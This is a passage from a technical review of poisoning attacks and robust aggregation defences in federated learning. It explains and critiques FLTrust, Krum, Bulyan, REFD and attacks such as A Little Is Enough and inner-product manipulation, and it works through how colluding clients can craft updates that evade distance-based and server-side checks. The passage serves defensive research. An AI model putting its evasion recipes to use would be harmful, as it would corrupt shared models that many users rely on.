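| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

LFR fully protects the trimmed mean against the attack designed for it, but leaves Krum with an error of 0.58, probably because Krum adopts a single update. If colluders send nearly identical updates and Krum picks one of them, leaving that one out makes Krum pick another. The two resulting models hardly differ, so LFR, which checks clients one at a time, finds no harm in any of the colluders.

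ERR probably does worse than LFR because the error rate is a coarser measure than the loss, which changes even when no prediction does. On 100 images, the error rate can change only in steps of one percentage point, and one client among 100 will often not change any prediction.

### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues took another approach in FLTrust (2020). In each round the server trains on its root dataset, as if it were a client, and obtains its own update $\Delta_0$. It then compares directions. The trust in client $i$ is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, or zero if the cosine is negative:

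$$c_i=\max\!\left(0,\frac{\langle\Delta_i,\Delta_0\rangle}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\right).$$

The server rescales every client's update to the length of its own update, so a client gains nothing by sending a large one. It then averages the rescaled updates with the weights $c_i$, and a reversed update gets a weight of zero.

Colluders can still add a harmful component at right angles to the server's update, $\Delta_0$. A client whose update is at an angle $\theta$ to $\Delta_0$ gets weight $\cos\theta$ and has a harmful component of $\sin\theta$. The product of the two is largest at 45°, where the client gets 71% of full weight. Suppose 20 of 100 clients do this in the same harmful direction, while the honest clients have a cosine of 0.5 with the server and their deviations cancel out. The combined update then moves one third as far in the harmful direction as in the server's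 direction. This is an illustrative calculation, not a test result, and the attackers would need a fair idea of $\Delta_0$. It shows why agreement among colluders matters even when the server doesn't rely on clients' reports.

### Clustering clients by loss

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a rule that does not require knowing how many clients are corrupted. The server measures the loss of every submitted model on its trusted data, then splits the losses into two groups with 2-means clustering, which starts with the lowest and highest losses as centres and assigns each of the others to the nearer one. The server averages the models in the low-loss group and discards the rest. The method is supposed to work with one honest client besides the server.

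They tested it with ten clients, five of them malicious from round 15 onwards. These are average accuracies, in per cent, compared with Multi-Krum, the strongest other rule they tested.

| Attack | Dataset | Clustering | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | MNIST | 98.41 | 49.82 |
| Flipped labels | Fashion-MNIST | 88.67 | 43.11 |
| Flipped labels | CIFAR-10 | 64.90 | 65.06 |
| Reversed updates | CIFAR-10 | 65.48 | 65.46 |
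| Added noise | CIFAR-10 | 64.89 | 65.37 |

The advantage is very large in the first two rows and absent in the others. Multi-Krum's guarantee didn't apply anyway, because half the clients were malicious. The attackers acted independently, but they all replaced label $c$ with $9-c$, so their updates resembled each other as if the attackers had colluded. That similarity is enough to defeat a distance-based rule, but a server can still detect the attack by checking whether the resulting models misclassify its images.

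Colluding clients could exploit the clustering step by letting one of them be rejected so that the others are accepted. Suppose six honest models have losses around 0.5 and three harmful ones have losses of 0.9. If a tenth client, also corrupted, sends a model with a loss of 0.9, the clustering separates the honest models from the corrupted ones. If it instead sends a ruined model with a loss of 10, that model forms the high-loss group by itself, and the server accepts the three harmful models.

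Kritharakis and colleagues did not test such a decoy. Their published theoretical argument does not rule it out, because it applies to a server that keeps only the model with the lowest loss. Unlike that model, the average of a low-loss cluster can have a higher loss on the trusted data than the honest average.

### An attack without data, and a defence that looks at predictions

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fabricated Flips*, asked how much an attacker needs to know. Their attacker has no training data and can't see honest updates. It has only the shared model that the server sends to every client, and uses it to make artificial images in one of two ways:

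- DFA-R passes random pixels through a small trainable filter and adjusts the filter until the shared model gives every class the same probability. The attacker then labels the images with one randomly chosen class.
- DFA-G trains an image generator to produce pictures that the shared model does not assign to a chosen class, and labels them all as that class.

The attacker trains on these images and sends the resulting update. It adds a term to the training loss that keeps the length of its update close to that of the last change in the shared model, which is a good guess at what honest updates look like. All the corrupted clients can send the same update.

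With 100 clients, 20 of them corrupted and ten selected per round, DFA-G got 89% of its updates past Multi-Krum on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 50% with plain averaging and no attack. Under attack, it was about 24% with Multi-Krum and 12.5% with the trimmed mean, though the defences themselves may account for part of the drop. Huang and colleagues say that the median does badly on CIFAR-10 even without attackers when clients' data differ.

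Their defence, REFD, also uses clean data on the server, but it examines a model's predictions instead of its loss. Let $A_i$ be the numbers of reference images that client $i$'s model assigns to each class. The balance value is $B_i=1/\operatorname{std}(A_i)$, which is low if the model favours some classes. The confidence value $V_i$ is the average probability that the model gives to its preferred class. REFD combines them into

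$$D_i=\frac{2B_iV_i}{B_i+V_i}$$

at the default setting and rejects the clients with the lowest scores, two out of ten in the tests.

REFD works well against the attack it was made for. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy without an attack was 82%. With REFD, it was within two points of that under DFA-G and about ten points lower under DFA-R. With very uneven data, REFD kept accuracy above 70%, compared with around 40% for Bulyan, which combines Krum and a trimmed mean.

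The formula may explain why DFA-R is harder to stop. With 10,000 reference images, even a small standard deviation of 50 between class counts reduces $B_i$ to 0.02. The confidence value, which is meant to catch low-confidence models such as those of DFA-R, is far larger and so hardly affects the score, at least if the server uses raw counts as the definition states. Halving confidence from 0.7 to 0.35 lowers $D_i$ by less than 3%, while raising the standard deviation from 50 to 52 lowers it by almost 4%.

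Huang and colleagues call REFD "not a generic defense" and recommend combining it with others. REFD did worse than existing defences against Min-Max, an attack that uses knowledge of honest updates to keep malicious ones within their range, because these malicious updates don't necessarily bias the model or lower the confidence of its predictions.

### Backdoors that leave the clean loss alone

All these checks use ordinary clean examples, and a backdoor attacker has every reason to do well on those. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, write the usual attacker's objective as

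$$\text{loss on clean data}+\lambda\cdot\text{loss on triggered data}+\alpha\lVert\theta-\theta_t\rVert^2,$$

where the triggered examples carry the attacker's chosen label, $\theta$ is the client's model and $\theta_t$ is the shared one. The first term is what a server with a root dataset measures. The third keeps the update short, which helps against distance-based rules and against Zeno's size penalty. The attacker is minimising the same quantities that the server inspects.

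Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed early on that a client could plant a backdoor by scaling up its update until it replaced the shared model. Scaling makes an update conspicuous, and FLTrust's rescaling would undo it, but the backdoor need not raise the loss on clean data. Wang and colleagues (2020) then used edge cases, unusual inputs that rarely occur in ordinary data. If five of 10,000 reference images resemble the attacker's edge case, a model that gets all five wrong because of the backdoor has an error rate only 0.05 percentage points higher.

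Defences can also fail when the server trains on its own data instead of only measuring loss with them. In a defence called FedDF, the server trains the next shared model to imitate the clients' combined predictions on unlabelled data, in the hope that this removes the backdoor. Fang and Chen report that three backdoor attacks got past FedDF and two related defences on CIFAR-10, with four malicious clients out of 20. If none of the server's images contains the trigger, nothing in the training directly teaches the model to stop responding to it.

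More recently, *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured a related harm, unfairness between groups, using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A fifth of the clients flipped the recorded race in their training data. With FLTrust as the defence and similar data on all clients, a server that checked only overall accuracy would have detected just a small drop, from 64.52% to 63.67%. But the difference between racial groups in the rate of correctly predicted positives rose from 10.3 to 19.6 percentage points, about as high as under plain averaging.

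This evidence has problems. When clients' data differed, FLTrust's gap was already 20.0 points without an attack and did not rise with one. When their data was similar, an attack that did not alter the race column raised the gap to 19.0 points, so the flipping may not have been the specific cause. Li, Zhou and colleagues also give identical accuracy and fairness figures for a second attack, which adds manipulated updates to the flipping. That is unlikely to be a coincidence and may be a mistake in the table. The result still illustrates how overall accuracy can hide harm to a group, but it doesn't measure how well backdoors evade FLTrust.

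### Small harms over many rounds

An attacker doesn't need to damage the model noticeably in any single round. Fang and colleagues considered a server that monitors the shared model's training error and returns to an earlier version if the error suddenly rises. Under their attack, the error keeps falling until training converges, but the model ends up much worse than it would have been without the attack.

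They also gave the server an unrealistic advantage by letting it choose the final shared model from whichever round had the lowest test error. For a neural network on MNIST, the attack still raised that error by 590% under Krum, 100% under the trimmed mean and 83% under the median. Corrupted clients had been active from the start, so the server had no good earlier model to go back to.

This experiment concerns a server that monitors only the shared model. Zeno and LFR instead judge each client in every round and always discard the worst few, so attackers have no fixed threshold to stay under. But a harmful update survives if it ranks above the worst honest ones. It can even lower the root loss a little and still do harm, if it lowers the loss less than an honest update would or also pulls the model in another direction. Zeno's bound does not rule this out, because it no longer guarantees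 progress once the gradient is small compared with the noise in honest updates.

### A root dataset that is too small or unlike the clients' data

A server-side check can do harm by rejecting honest clients. In the last row of the table for ERR and LFR, the attack raised the median's error from 0.13 to 0.19, and adding ERR raised it further to 0.25. Fang and colleagues attribute such results to the removal of honest models. They also warn that both checks slow down learning from new data, because the server may mistake an unfamiliar update for a malicious one.

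The server seems to need little clean data. Zeno still worked with a single clean example per round, and REFD did about as well with 1,000 reference images as with 10,000. But these results come from favourable conditions. Fang and colleagues took their validation images from the benchmark's test set, as did Kritharakis and colleagues, and REFD's reference set was the entire test set, so the server's data had the same distribution as the data used to judge the final model. None of these experiments tests a server whose clean data come from a different source.

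Suppose the server's images of digits contain no nines. An honest client whose data is mostly nines trains a model that predicts "nine" more often. This raises the loss on the server's images, so Zeno or LFR may discard the client's update. A malicious client that labels every nine as a four may not noticeably raise that loss, so the same defences may accept its update.

The same mismatch helps colluders against FLTrust. In the earlier example, honest clients' updates had a cosine of 0.5 with the server's update, and the harmful movement was one third the size of the useful movement. If the root data are so unrepresentative that this cosine drops to 0.2, the server gives honest clients less weight but colluders the same weight as before, and the harmful movement grows to about three quarters the size of the useful movement.

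REFD has a similar problem. It needs a reference set with equal numbers of each class, and an honest client that has seen only two classes will make very unbalanced predictions on it. REFD still did well in tests with uneven data, and on CIFAR-10 it sometimes beat plain averaging without any attack. This may be because discarding the honest clients with the most uneven data improves accuracy on a balanced test set. If so, the test would not measure the accuracy the model loses on those clients' data.

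### Does a root dataset belong in federated learning?

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who built the *BackFed* benchmark for backdoor attacks, object to the whole approach. They list FLTrust among the methods with unrealistic assumptions, because clean data on the server "contradicts FL's core privacy guarantees". Their threat model gives the server no clean validation data.

Kritharakis and colleagues reply in effect that the server may have collected trusted data before the federation began, or that an honest client could take over the server's role. Li, Zhou and colleagues take a middle position. They think one server often can't feasibly collect a large validation set, so their server holds 1% of the original training data and generates another 4% as synthetic data from statistical patterns in that 1%. The synthetic data can't supply reliable information about groups or cases missing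 from the real sample.

Dao and colleagues seem to overstate the privacy objection. In federated learning, clients are promised that their data will stay with them, and a server can buy or label a few hundred examples of its own without breaking that promise. Asking clients to hand over part of their data would break it.

The practical objection is harder to answer. A company can easily photograph and label some handwritten digits, but it can't easily obtain a representative sample of private messages or medical records, which is often why it uses federated learning. In *Fabricated Flips*, Huang and colleagues justify an attack that needs no data by pointing to tasks such as classifying a rare disease, where outsiders can't get examples. Their defence, REFD, however, requires the server to have labelled examples for the same task, in equal numbers for every class. They leave open how much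 data a defence needs.

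## How can a harmful update lie closer to the others than an honest one?

Distance-based rules compare updates only with each other, so the server needs no clean data. They work only if harmful updates lie far from honest ones. In a model with many parameters, though, an attacker can build a harmful update that is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another.

### Distances in many dimensions

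The following derivation is worked out here and does not come from any of the papers. Suppose that the honest clients' updates have the common mean $\mu$, and that each of their $d$ entries varies independently around it with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two honest updates $x_i$ and $x_k$ then differ on average by

$$\mathbb E\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2=2\sigma^2d.$$

The factor 2 appears because both updates contain noise. A corrupted client sends the mean itself, shifted by $z$ standard deviations in every entry, up in some entries and down in others. This update $x_c$ contains no noise, only the shift, so its distance from an honest update is

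$$\mathbb E\lVert x_c-x_i\rVert^2=(1+z^2)\,\sigma^2d.$$

The squared distance between the harmful update and an honest one is less than $2\sigma^2d$, the usual value for two honest clients, whenever $z$ is below 1. At $z=0.5$ it is $1.25\sigma^2d$, more than a third lower.

Chance hardly affects this ordering in a large model. If the noise is normally distributed and the model has 80,000 parameters, the squared distance between two honest updates typically varies by only about half a per cent. Almost all honest updates therefore lie near the surface of a sphere with radius $\sigma\sqrt d$ around the mean. The corrupted update lies inside the sphere, $z\sigma\sqrt d$ from its centre.

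Real noise is correlated across parameters. This correlation doesn't change either average, but it makes distances vary more between pairs of clients, so an honest update can end up closer to the rest than the corrupted one.

### Why a small shift does harm

A shift that always points the same way adds up over rounds, while honest noise mostly cancels because its direction differs for each client and each round. With 100 clients, 20 of them corrupted with $z=0.9$, and a server that uses plain averaging, the shift moves the average by $0.18\sigma\sqrt d$ in one round, and the noise of the 80 honest clients moves it by about $0.09\sigma\sqrt d$. Over 100 rounds, the shift grows to $18\sigma\sqrt d$, but the noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds, to $0.9\sigma\sqrt d$. If the server uses Krum and picks a corrupted update each time, the shift moves the model by the full $0.9\sigma\sqrt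 d$ in every round.

As the model gets worse, the honest clients' updates oppose the drift more strongly, until they cancel the shift and the drift stops. Training is then stuck at a point where the honest updates still share a direction that would improve the model.

A server that knew the direction of the shift could easily detect the corrupted update. Along that direction, an honest update deviates from the mean by about $\sigma$ and the corrupted one by $z\sigma\sqrt d$, which is 255 times as much for $z=0.9$ and 80,000 parameters. But the server doesn't know the direction, and the total distance also includes 79,999 other directions in which only the honest update has noise.

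### One large change among many parameters

The attacker can also concentrate the shift in a single parameter. If the attacker changes one entry of the mean by $\gamma$, the squared distance to an honest update is $\sigma^2d+\gamma^2$, which is below $2\sigma^2d as long as $\gamma<\sigma\sqrt d$. That allows a change of about 280 standard deviations in a network with 80,000 parameters, and 1,000 in one with a million.

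*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed that this leeway grows at least with $\sqrt d$ for the distance-based rules it studied. The attacker reads the honest updates, computes their mean and adds $\gamma$ to one entry. It estimates the largest $\gamma$ at which the rule still selects the resulting update, and all corrupted clients send that update. Krum's convergence proof still holds, but a neural network's loss has many points where training can settle, and the attack pushes the model towards a useless one.

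On MNIST, with 27 of 57 clients corrupted, El Mhamdi and colleagues ran the attack for only the first 50 epochs, and Krum's model had still not recovered 950 epochs later. On CIFAR-10, with 18 of 39 clients corrupted and the attack running throughout, Krum lost 33% of its accuracy. These proportions are extreme, but the attack also ruined Krum's MNIST model with only 9 of 39 clients corrupted. In that test, Krum withstood the attack when the learning rate was reduced from 1 to 0.2, though it learned slowly.

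Their remedy, Bulyan, has two stages. The server first applies Krum repeatedly, each time setting aside the chosen update and running the rule on the rest, until it has $n-2f$ updates. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the $n-4f$ values nearest to it. This second stage discards any absurd value in a single parameter that survives the first. Bulyan requires $n\ge4f+3$, so it tolerates corruption of slightly less than a quarter of the clients, compared with almost half for Krum.

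Bulyan defeated the attack it was designed to stop. With 9 corrupted clients out of 39, models trained with Bulyan on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were as accurate as models trained by averaging only the honest updates. Training was slower than with averaging when clients computed their gradients from very few images, but the difference was small with batches of at least 24 images on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10.

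Bulyan's guarantee is narrower than this result suggests. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each entry of its output is on average within a multiple of $\sigma_{\text{total}}/\sqrt d$ of any honest client's value, where $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ bounds the deviation of an entire honest update. In the notation above, $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the bound is a multiple of $\sigma$, the ordinary variation of one parameter. Bulyan therefore prevents a shift of 280 standard deviations in one parameter, but not a shift of one standard deviation in every parameter, which has a similar total length.

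The dependence on dimension remains a problem for most existing robust methods, according to *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, a 2026 conference paper by Liu, Huang and colleagues.

### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, spread the shift over every parameter. This is the attack, often called LIE, that FedLAW failed to stop on CIFAR-100. The attacker doesn't need to see any honest client's update. Each corrupted client first trains honestly on its own data, and the attacker uses these results to estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each parameter $j$. All corrupted clients then send

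$$\mu_j+z\,\sigma_j\quad\text{for every parameter } j.$$

Estimating the mean from a few clients adds little error. With 12 corrupted clients, the estimate is typically off by $\sigma_j/\sqrt{12}$, or about $0.29\sigma_j$, which adds only one twelfth of $\sigma^2d$ to the squared distance. The error is this small because the honest clients in these experiments draw their data from one distribution, so the corrupted clients' own data are a fair sample.

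The size of $z$ depends on what the attacker needs in order to control the median. With $n$ clients, $m$ of them corrupted, a majority is $\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor$ clients, so the attacker needs

$$s=\left\lfloor\frac n2+1\right\rfloor-m$$

honest clients whose values happen to lie even farther out than its own. It picks the largest $z$ for which that many probably do. For 50 clients with 24 corrupted, $s=26-24=2$.

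In a version from February 2019, Baruch and colleagues set $z$ to 1.75, the value below which a fraction $(n-s)/n=0.96$ of a normal distribution lies. This is too high, because the attack requires two honest values farther out than $z$, and on average only one of 26 normally distributed honest values is more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. A reviewer of the paper read the formula as $(n-m-s)/(n-m)$, which counts only honest clients. This gives $24/26\approx0.923$ and $z\approx1.43$, and on average two of the 26 honest values are then farther out.

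Even this is less certain than the "high probability" Baruch and colleagues describe. If honest values are normally distributed, at least two of the 26 honest values exceed the smaller threshold in about 60% of the parameters. In the rest, the attacker's value narrowly misses being the median, but its 24 extreme copies still push the median up to one of the highest honest values.

#### What the attack achieved

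To measure how much a shift reduces accuracy, Baruch and colleagues first applied it to all clients at once, without any defence. On CIFAR-10, a shift of half a standard deviation reduced the best accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%, and a shift of one standard deviation reduced it to 20.9%. On MNIST, a shift of one standard deviation had a smaller effect, reducing accuracy from 96.1% to 82.4%. They attribute the difference to the fact that clients soon agree on how to change the model when the task is easy, which leaves little variation for an attacker to exploit.

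They then corrupted a minority of 51 clients. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for two attacks, with drops measured from the accuracy without an attack. The untargeted attack used 20% of clients and a $z$ of 1. The backdoor attack used 12 clients and a $z$ of only 0.2. Its clients trained the model to assign one class to any image with a bright square in the corner, then clipped each parameter to the range $\mu_j\pm z\sigma_j$.

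| Rule | Untargeted: drop in accuracy | Backdoor: triggered images in the attacker's class | Backdoor: accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |

Plain averaging does best in every column because it dilutes the attack. When a fifth of the clients shift their updates by one standard deviation, the average moves by only a fifth of a standard deviation. But averaging still isn't safe, since the trigger in a stronger backdoor attack on MNIST worked every time against it. Baruch and colleagues also suggest that an attacker reserve one corrupted client to send a huge update in case the server has no defence.

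The abstract of the published version of *A Little Is Enough* claims more broadly that less than 25% of workers colluding can degrade accuracy by 50% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figures above support this for Krum and Bulyan but not quite for the trimmed mean. Krum was by far the easiest to attack, losing a third of its accuracy with only 5% of clients corrupted.

Geometry explains part of this. At $z=1$ the corrupted update is as far from the honest ones as they are from each other, and Krum then selects it because the corrupted clients send identical copies. But Baruch and colleagues also report that Krum selected the malicious update on MNIST at $z=1.5$, with 12 of 51 clients corrupted. In the simple model, where updates are a common mean plus equal, independent noise, Krum should reject anything above about $z=1.36$, even with the identical copies. Real updates evidently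 do not fit that model, and at least in this experiment the difference helped the attacker.

#### Why Bulyan failed

Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean, even though it includes a version of that defence. With 51 clients, 12 of them corrupted, the first stage keeps 27 updates. If all 12 corrupted updates are among them, their share rises from 24% to 44%. By the reviewer's formula, the attacker can then control the median of these 27 with $z$ up to about 1.1. The second stage averages only the three values nearest the median for each parameter, and all three may come from corrupted clients.

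*SparseFed* (2021) also argues that once Krum lets a colluder through, the trimmed mean is unlikely to remove it. Fang and colleagues found that their attacks on Krum carry over to Bulyan. They add that Bulyan is too slow when there are many clients because it runs Krum repeatedly. El Mhamdi and colleagues had partly answered the speed objection, since the server can compute the distances once and reuse them, but *SparseFed* still describes Bulyan as inefficient for large numbers of clients.

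### Reversing the gradient quietly

The shift in "A Little Is Enough" doesn't depend on which direction would raise the loss. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, aim their attack. If $g$ is the true gradient, a training step can be expected to lower the loss only if the combined update agrees with $g$, meaning that their inner product is positive:

$$\langle g,\ F(x_1,\dots,x_n)\rangle>0.$$

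When $g$ is short, a vector can point the opposite way and still be within the distance that existing guarantees allow. In the inner-product manipulation attack, all corrupted clients send $-\epsilon\bar g$, where $\bar g$ is the mean of the honest gradients and $\epsilon$ is a positive number. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) shows that this attack is similar in form to LIE. Both send $\bar g$ plus a multiple of a vector, which is the negative of the standard deviations in LIE and $-\bar g$ in inner-product manipulation.

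The geometry explains why a reversed gradient can go unnoticed. The squared distance from $-\epsilon\bar g$ to an honest update is about

$$\sigma^2d+(1+\epsilon)^2\lVert g\rVert^2,$$

so the reversed update is closer than another honest one if $(1+\epsilon)\lVert g\rVert<\sigma\sqrt d$. Early in training the gradient may be too long for that. As the model improves, the gradient shrinks while the noise remains, and a reversed update becomes easier to hide.

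In a one-parameter example from Xie and colleagues, Krum selects a harmful update. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.22, and three corrupted clients each send −0.1. Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. The corrupted updates score 0.0244 and the best honest one scores 0.0304, so Krum selects −0.1 and the model moves in the wrong direction.

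To defeat the coordinate-wise median, attackers use the opposite tactic and send values that are large in magnitude. If 12 of 25 clients are corrupted and all send values below every honest one, the median is the lowest of the 13 honest values. Xie and colleagues prove that, for any distribution, the expected value of this median is negative whenever the true gradient is positive but below $\sigma/\sqrt{12}\approx0.29\sigma$. If the noise is normal, the lowest of 13 values is on average $1.67\sigma$ below the mean, so the attack succeeds for any positive gradient below $1.67\sigma$.

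Their theorem about Krum is less relevant to real systems because it requires honest gradients to be fairly close together and corrupted clients to make up almost half of the total. It also requires more than $2(\epsilon+2)^2/\epsilon^2+2$ honest clients, which is 884 for $\epsilon=0.1$. They point out that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and their experiments support this.

In those experiments, 25 clients trained a network on CIFAR-10, with 11 corrupted against Krum and 12 against the median. Krum failed when $\epsilon$ was 0.1, 0.5 or 1, but withstood the attack at $\epsilon=10$. The median failed at both $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\epsilon=10$, and it made no progress even when the corrupted clients sent zeros. These tests show that the direction of the attack matters as much as its size, but they are weak evidence about attacks by a small minority, since nearly half of the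 clients were corrupted. Plain averaging would have withstood the attack at $\epsilon=0.1$. If 11 of 25 clients send $-0.1\bar g$, the average is still $0.52\bar g$, which points the right way but is about half as long as $\bar g$.

Xie and colleagues also explain why the defences looked better in earlier tests. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against a reversed gradient scaled to a large length, which is the version Krum easily rejects. Yin and colleagues tested the median with flipped labels. Xie and colleagues think flipped labels probably put corrupted values on both sides of the honest ones, where they largely cancel, whereas an effective attacker puts them all on one side.

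### Do the attacks only work outside the defences' assumptions?

"A Little Is Enough" appeared at NeurIPS, where a reviewer objected that its message, "outside their working hypothesis, mainstream defense mechanisms do not work", might be a tautology. The reviewer wanted a proper analysis of what was wrong with the hypothesis, particularly whether honest clients vary too much for robust statistics to work.

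The objection is right that the attacks don't disprove any theorem. Xie and colleagues say explicitly that they do not consider the earlier guarantees wrong, and *A Little Is Enough* says in its abstract that the attack requires a high enough variance between workers' gradients. Krum's guarantee doesn't cover that case because it requires the true gradient to be much larger than the noise in honest estimates.

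Krum's guarantee offers little protection because its condition fails during ordinary training. Xie and colleagues observe that the gradient approaches zero as training converges, so with any fixed amount of noise the condition must eventually fail, and it fails sooner when training goes better. The condition is also demanding from the start. With 51 clients, 12 of them corrupted, as in Baruch and colleagues' MNIST test, the true gradient would have to be about 23.5 times as long as the typical error in one client's estimate of it.

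Blanchard and colleagues note that this error falls with the square root of the batch size, so clients can reduce it by using larger batches of data. If the error starts out as large as the gradient, meeting the condition takes about 550 times as much data per step. A data centre might manage that for a while, but a phone with a few hundred photos doesn't have enough data.

The objection does not hold for the median and the trimmed mean. Yin and colleagues' bounds do not require the gradient to be larger than the noise, but an attack can stay within those bounds and still ruin the model.

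Other criticisms in the reviews are harder to dismiss. One reviewer pointed out that some defences don't make the assumption that the paper attacks. DRACO uses redundant computation and assumes nothing about what corrupted workers send. (It is of little use in federated learning, because several workers would have to process the same data, and clients keep theirs private.) The same reviewer thought that testing three models on small datasets in one fixed setup did not provide enough evidence. Another asked whether the 12 malicious workers in the experiments had used only their own data. If they hadn't, the tests would not support the claim that the attack works without access to honest updates.

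### Aiming at the edge of what a defence accepts

*A Little Is Enough* uses the same kind of shift against every defence. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) fits the attack to the type of defence. It describes each defence by its boundary, the region within which the defence accepts updates. Under this scheme, Multi-Krum, the median and Bulyan have hard boundaries, so an update outside them has no influence. Other defences reduce an update's weight gradually.

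Their attack, BAPerturb, approximates the centre of the honest updates by the last change that the server sent out, which every client knows. Against a hard boundary, it then looks for an update $w$ that minimises

$$1-\cos(w,w_c)+\gamma\lVert w-w_c\rVert,$$

where $w_c$ is the estimated centre. Two constraints apply: the angle to the centre must not exceed a set limit, and the distance from it must be at least $M$. The minimum distance keeps the update from becoming harmless, and the rest keeps it from looking strange. Against the other types of boundary, the attacker picks an update with a middling similarity or trust score. In every case it then flips the signs of some entries, so that small errors accumulate over many rounds.

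Zhao and colleagues tested 13 aggregation rules on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each test ran for 2,000 rounds with 1,000 clients, and the server selected a tenth of the clients each round. They measured an attack's success by the final model's error rate, which includes errors the model would have made without the attack. The table gives this rate in per cent for seven of the rules. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 90%.

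| Rule | MNIST: LIE | MNIST: BAPerturb | CIFAR-10: LIE | CIFAR-10: BAPerturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 3.65 | 72.35 | 68.03 | 90.00 |
| Multi-Krum | 5.45 | 13.54 | 83.46 | 45.59 |
| Median | 4.85 | 38.22 | 73.63 | 83.58 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.85 | 68.87 | 73.02 | 90.00 |
| Bulyan | 3.68 | 72.18 | 64.46 | 90.00 |
| FLAME | 0.98 | 1.65 | 14.77 | 17.86 |
| RoseAgg | 0.75 | 1.88 | 39.02 | 19.91 |

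BAPerturb is far more destructive than LIE on MNIST, where LIE hardly works. On CIFAR-10 its advantage is smaller, and against Multi-Krum it is much less effective than LIE or the Min-Max attack, which raised the error to 90%. FLAME and RoseAgg, two newer defences, largely withstand BAPerturb. Their softer boundaries alone don't explain this, because FoolsGold also reduces the weight of suspicious updates gradually, yet its error reached 90% on CIFAR-10.

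The results are weaker evidence of stealth than the paper's title suggests. A minority of clients sending inconspicuous updates should do little harm to a plain average, as in Baruch and colleagues' MNIST test, yet BAPerturb raised the error under plain averaging to 72% on MNIST. That suggests either that the malicious updates were large or that a large share of clients was corrupted. Zhao and colleagues assume that the share is below one half, but they report neither its value in these tests nor how far the malicious updates were from the honest ones. Multi-Krum's relatively good results are also consistent with malicious updates that were often far enough from the honest ones for a distance check to reject.

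Zhao and colleagues recommend that servers monitor the boundary and adjust it as training proceeds. This could stop an attacker who relies on last round's boundary. It would not stop one who sends the honest mean shifted by less than one standard deviation, because any sphere around the mean large enough to admit the honest updates also contains the shifted one.

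## What do colluding clients gain over the same number acting alone?

In the attacks on Krum described so far, the corrupted clients usually sent the same vector. Colluding clients can pool what they know to better estimate where the honest updates lie. They can also send near-identical updates, which makes them each other's near neighbours and helps them against rules such as Krum that count neighbours. They do more harm if they all push in one direction, because pushes in different directions partly cancel. How much each advantage helps depends on the aggregation rule.

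### Pooling what the clients know

The earlier simple model, a common mean plus independent noise, gives a rough measure of these gains. In units of $\sigma^2d$, the squared distance was 2 between two honest updates and $1+z^2$ between the shifted mean and an honest update. The calculations with this model are this report's own.

A client acting alone doesn't know the mean. If it shifts its own honest update, which is as noisy as anyone else's, the result is $2+z^2$ from the others. Honest updates are 2 apart, so even a small shift puts it farther away than an honest update. If $c$ clients average their honest updates before shifting, the distance falls to $1+1/c+z^2$. For ten clients this is $1.1+z^2$, which is below 2 for any $z$ under 0.95.

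A lone client, however, can also learn about the others' updates from the shared model. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, point out that updates change little from round to round once a model is close to convergence. One client can then estimate what the others will send by subtracting its own contribution from the last change in the shared model. So pooling should matter most early in training, when the last round is less useful for predicting the next. *PoisonedFL* (2024) criticises earlier attacks for needing honest clients' updates or data, and instead keeps its attack consistent from round to round.

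Fang and colleagues measured part of this gain on MNIST. Their colluders, a fifth of the clients, averaged their own honest models to guess whether each parameter of the shared model would rise or fall. Ten colluders guessed correctly for 72% of the parameters and twenty for 76%, so doubling the group helped only slightly. Fang and colleagues don't report how often a lone client would guess correctly, which would show the benefit of pooling more directly.

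### Identical copies under Krum

Identical copies are at distance zero from each other, which lowers their Krum scores. Suppose there are 50 clients and Krum is set to tolerate ten corrupted ones, so it scores each update by its distances to its $n-f-2=38$ nearest neighbours. To isolate the effect of copying, assume that every attacker knows the exact mean.

A lone attacker's neighbours are all honest, so it scores $38(1+z^2)$. If $z$ is at least 1, an honest client's 38 nearest neighbours are also honest, so that client scores $38\times2=76$. The attacker therefore scores lower than an honest client only if $z$ is below 1.

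Ten attackers who each shift the mean in their own random direction do no better. Two of them are $2z^2$ apart, which is more than $1+z^2$ once $z$ exceeds 1, so they don't help each other when they would need it.

If the ten colluding clients send identical updates, each has nine neighbours at distance zero, so only 29 honest neighbours add to its score. That score is $29(1+z^2)$, which is below 76 when $z$ is below about 1.27.

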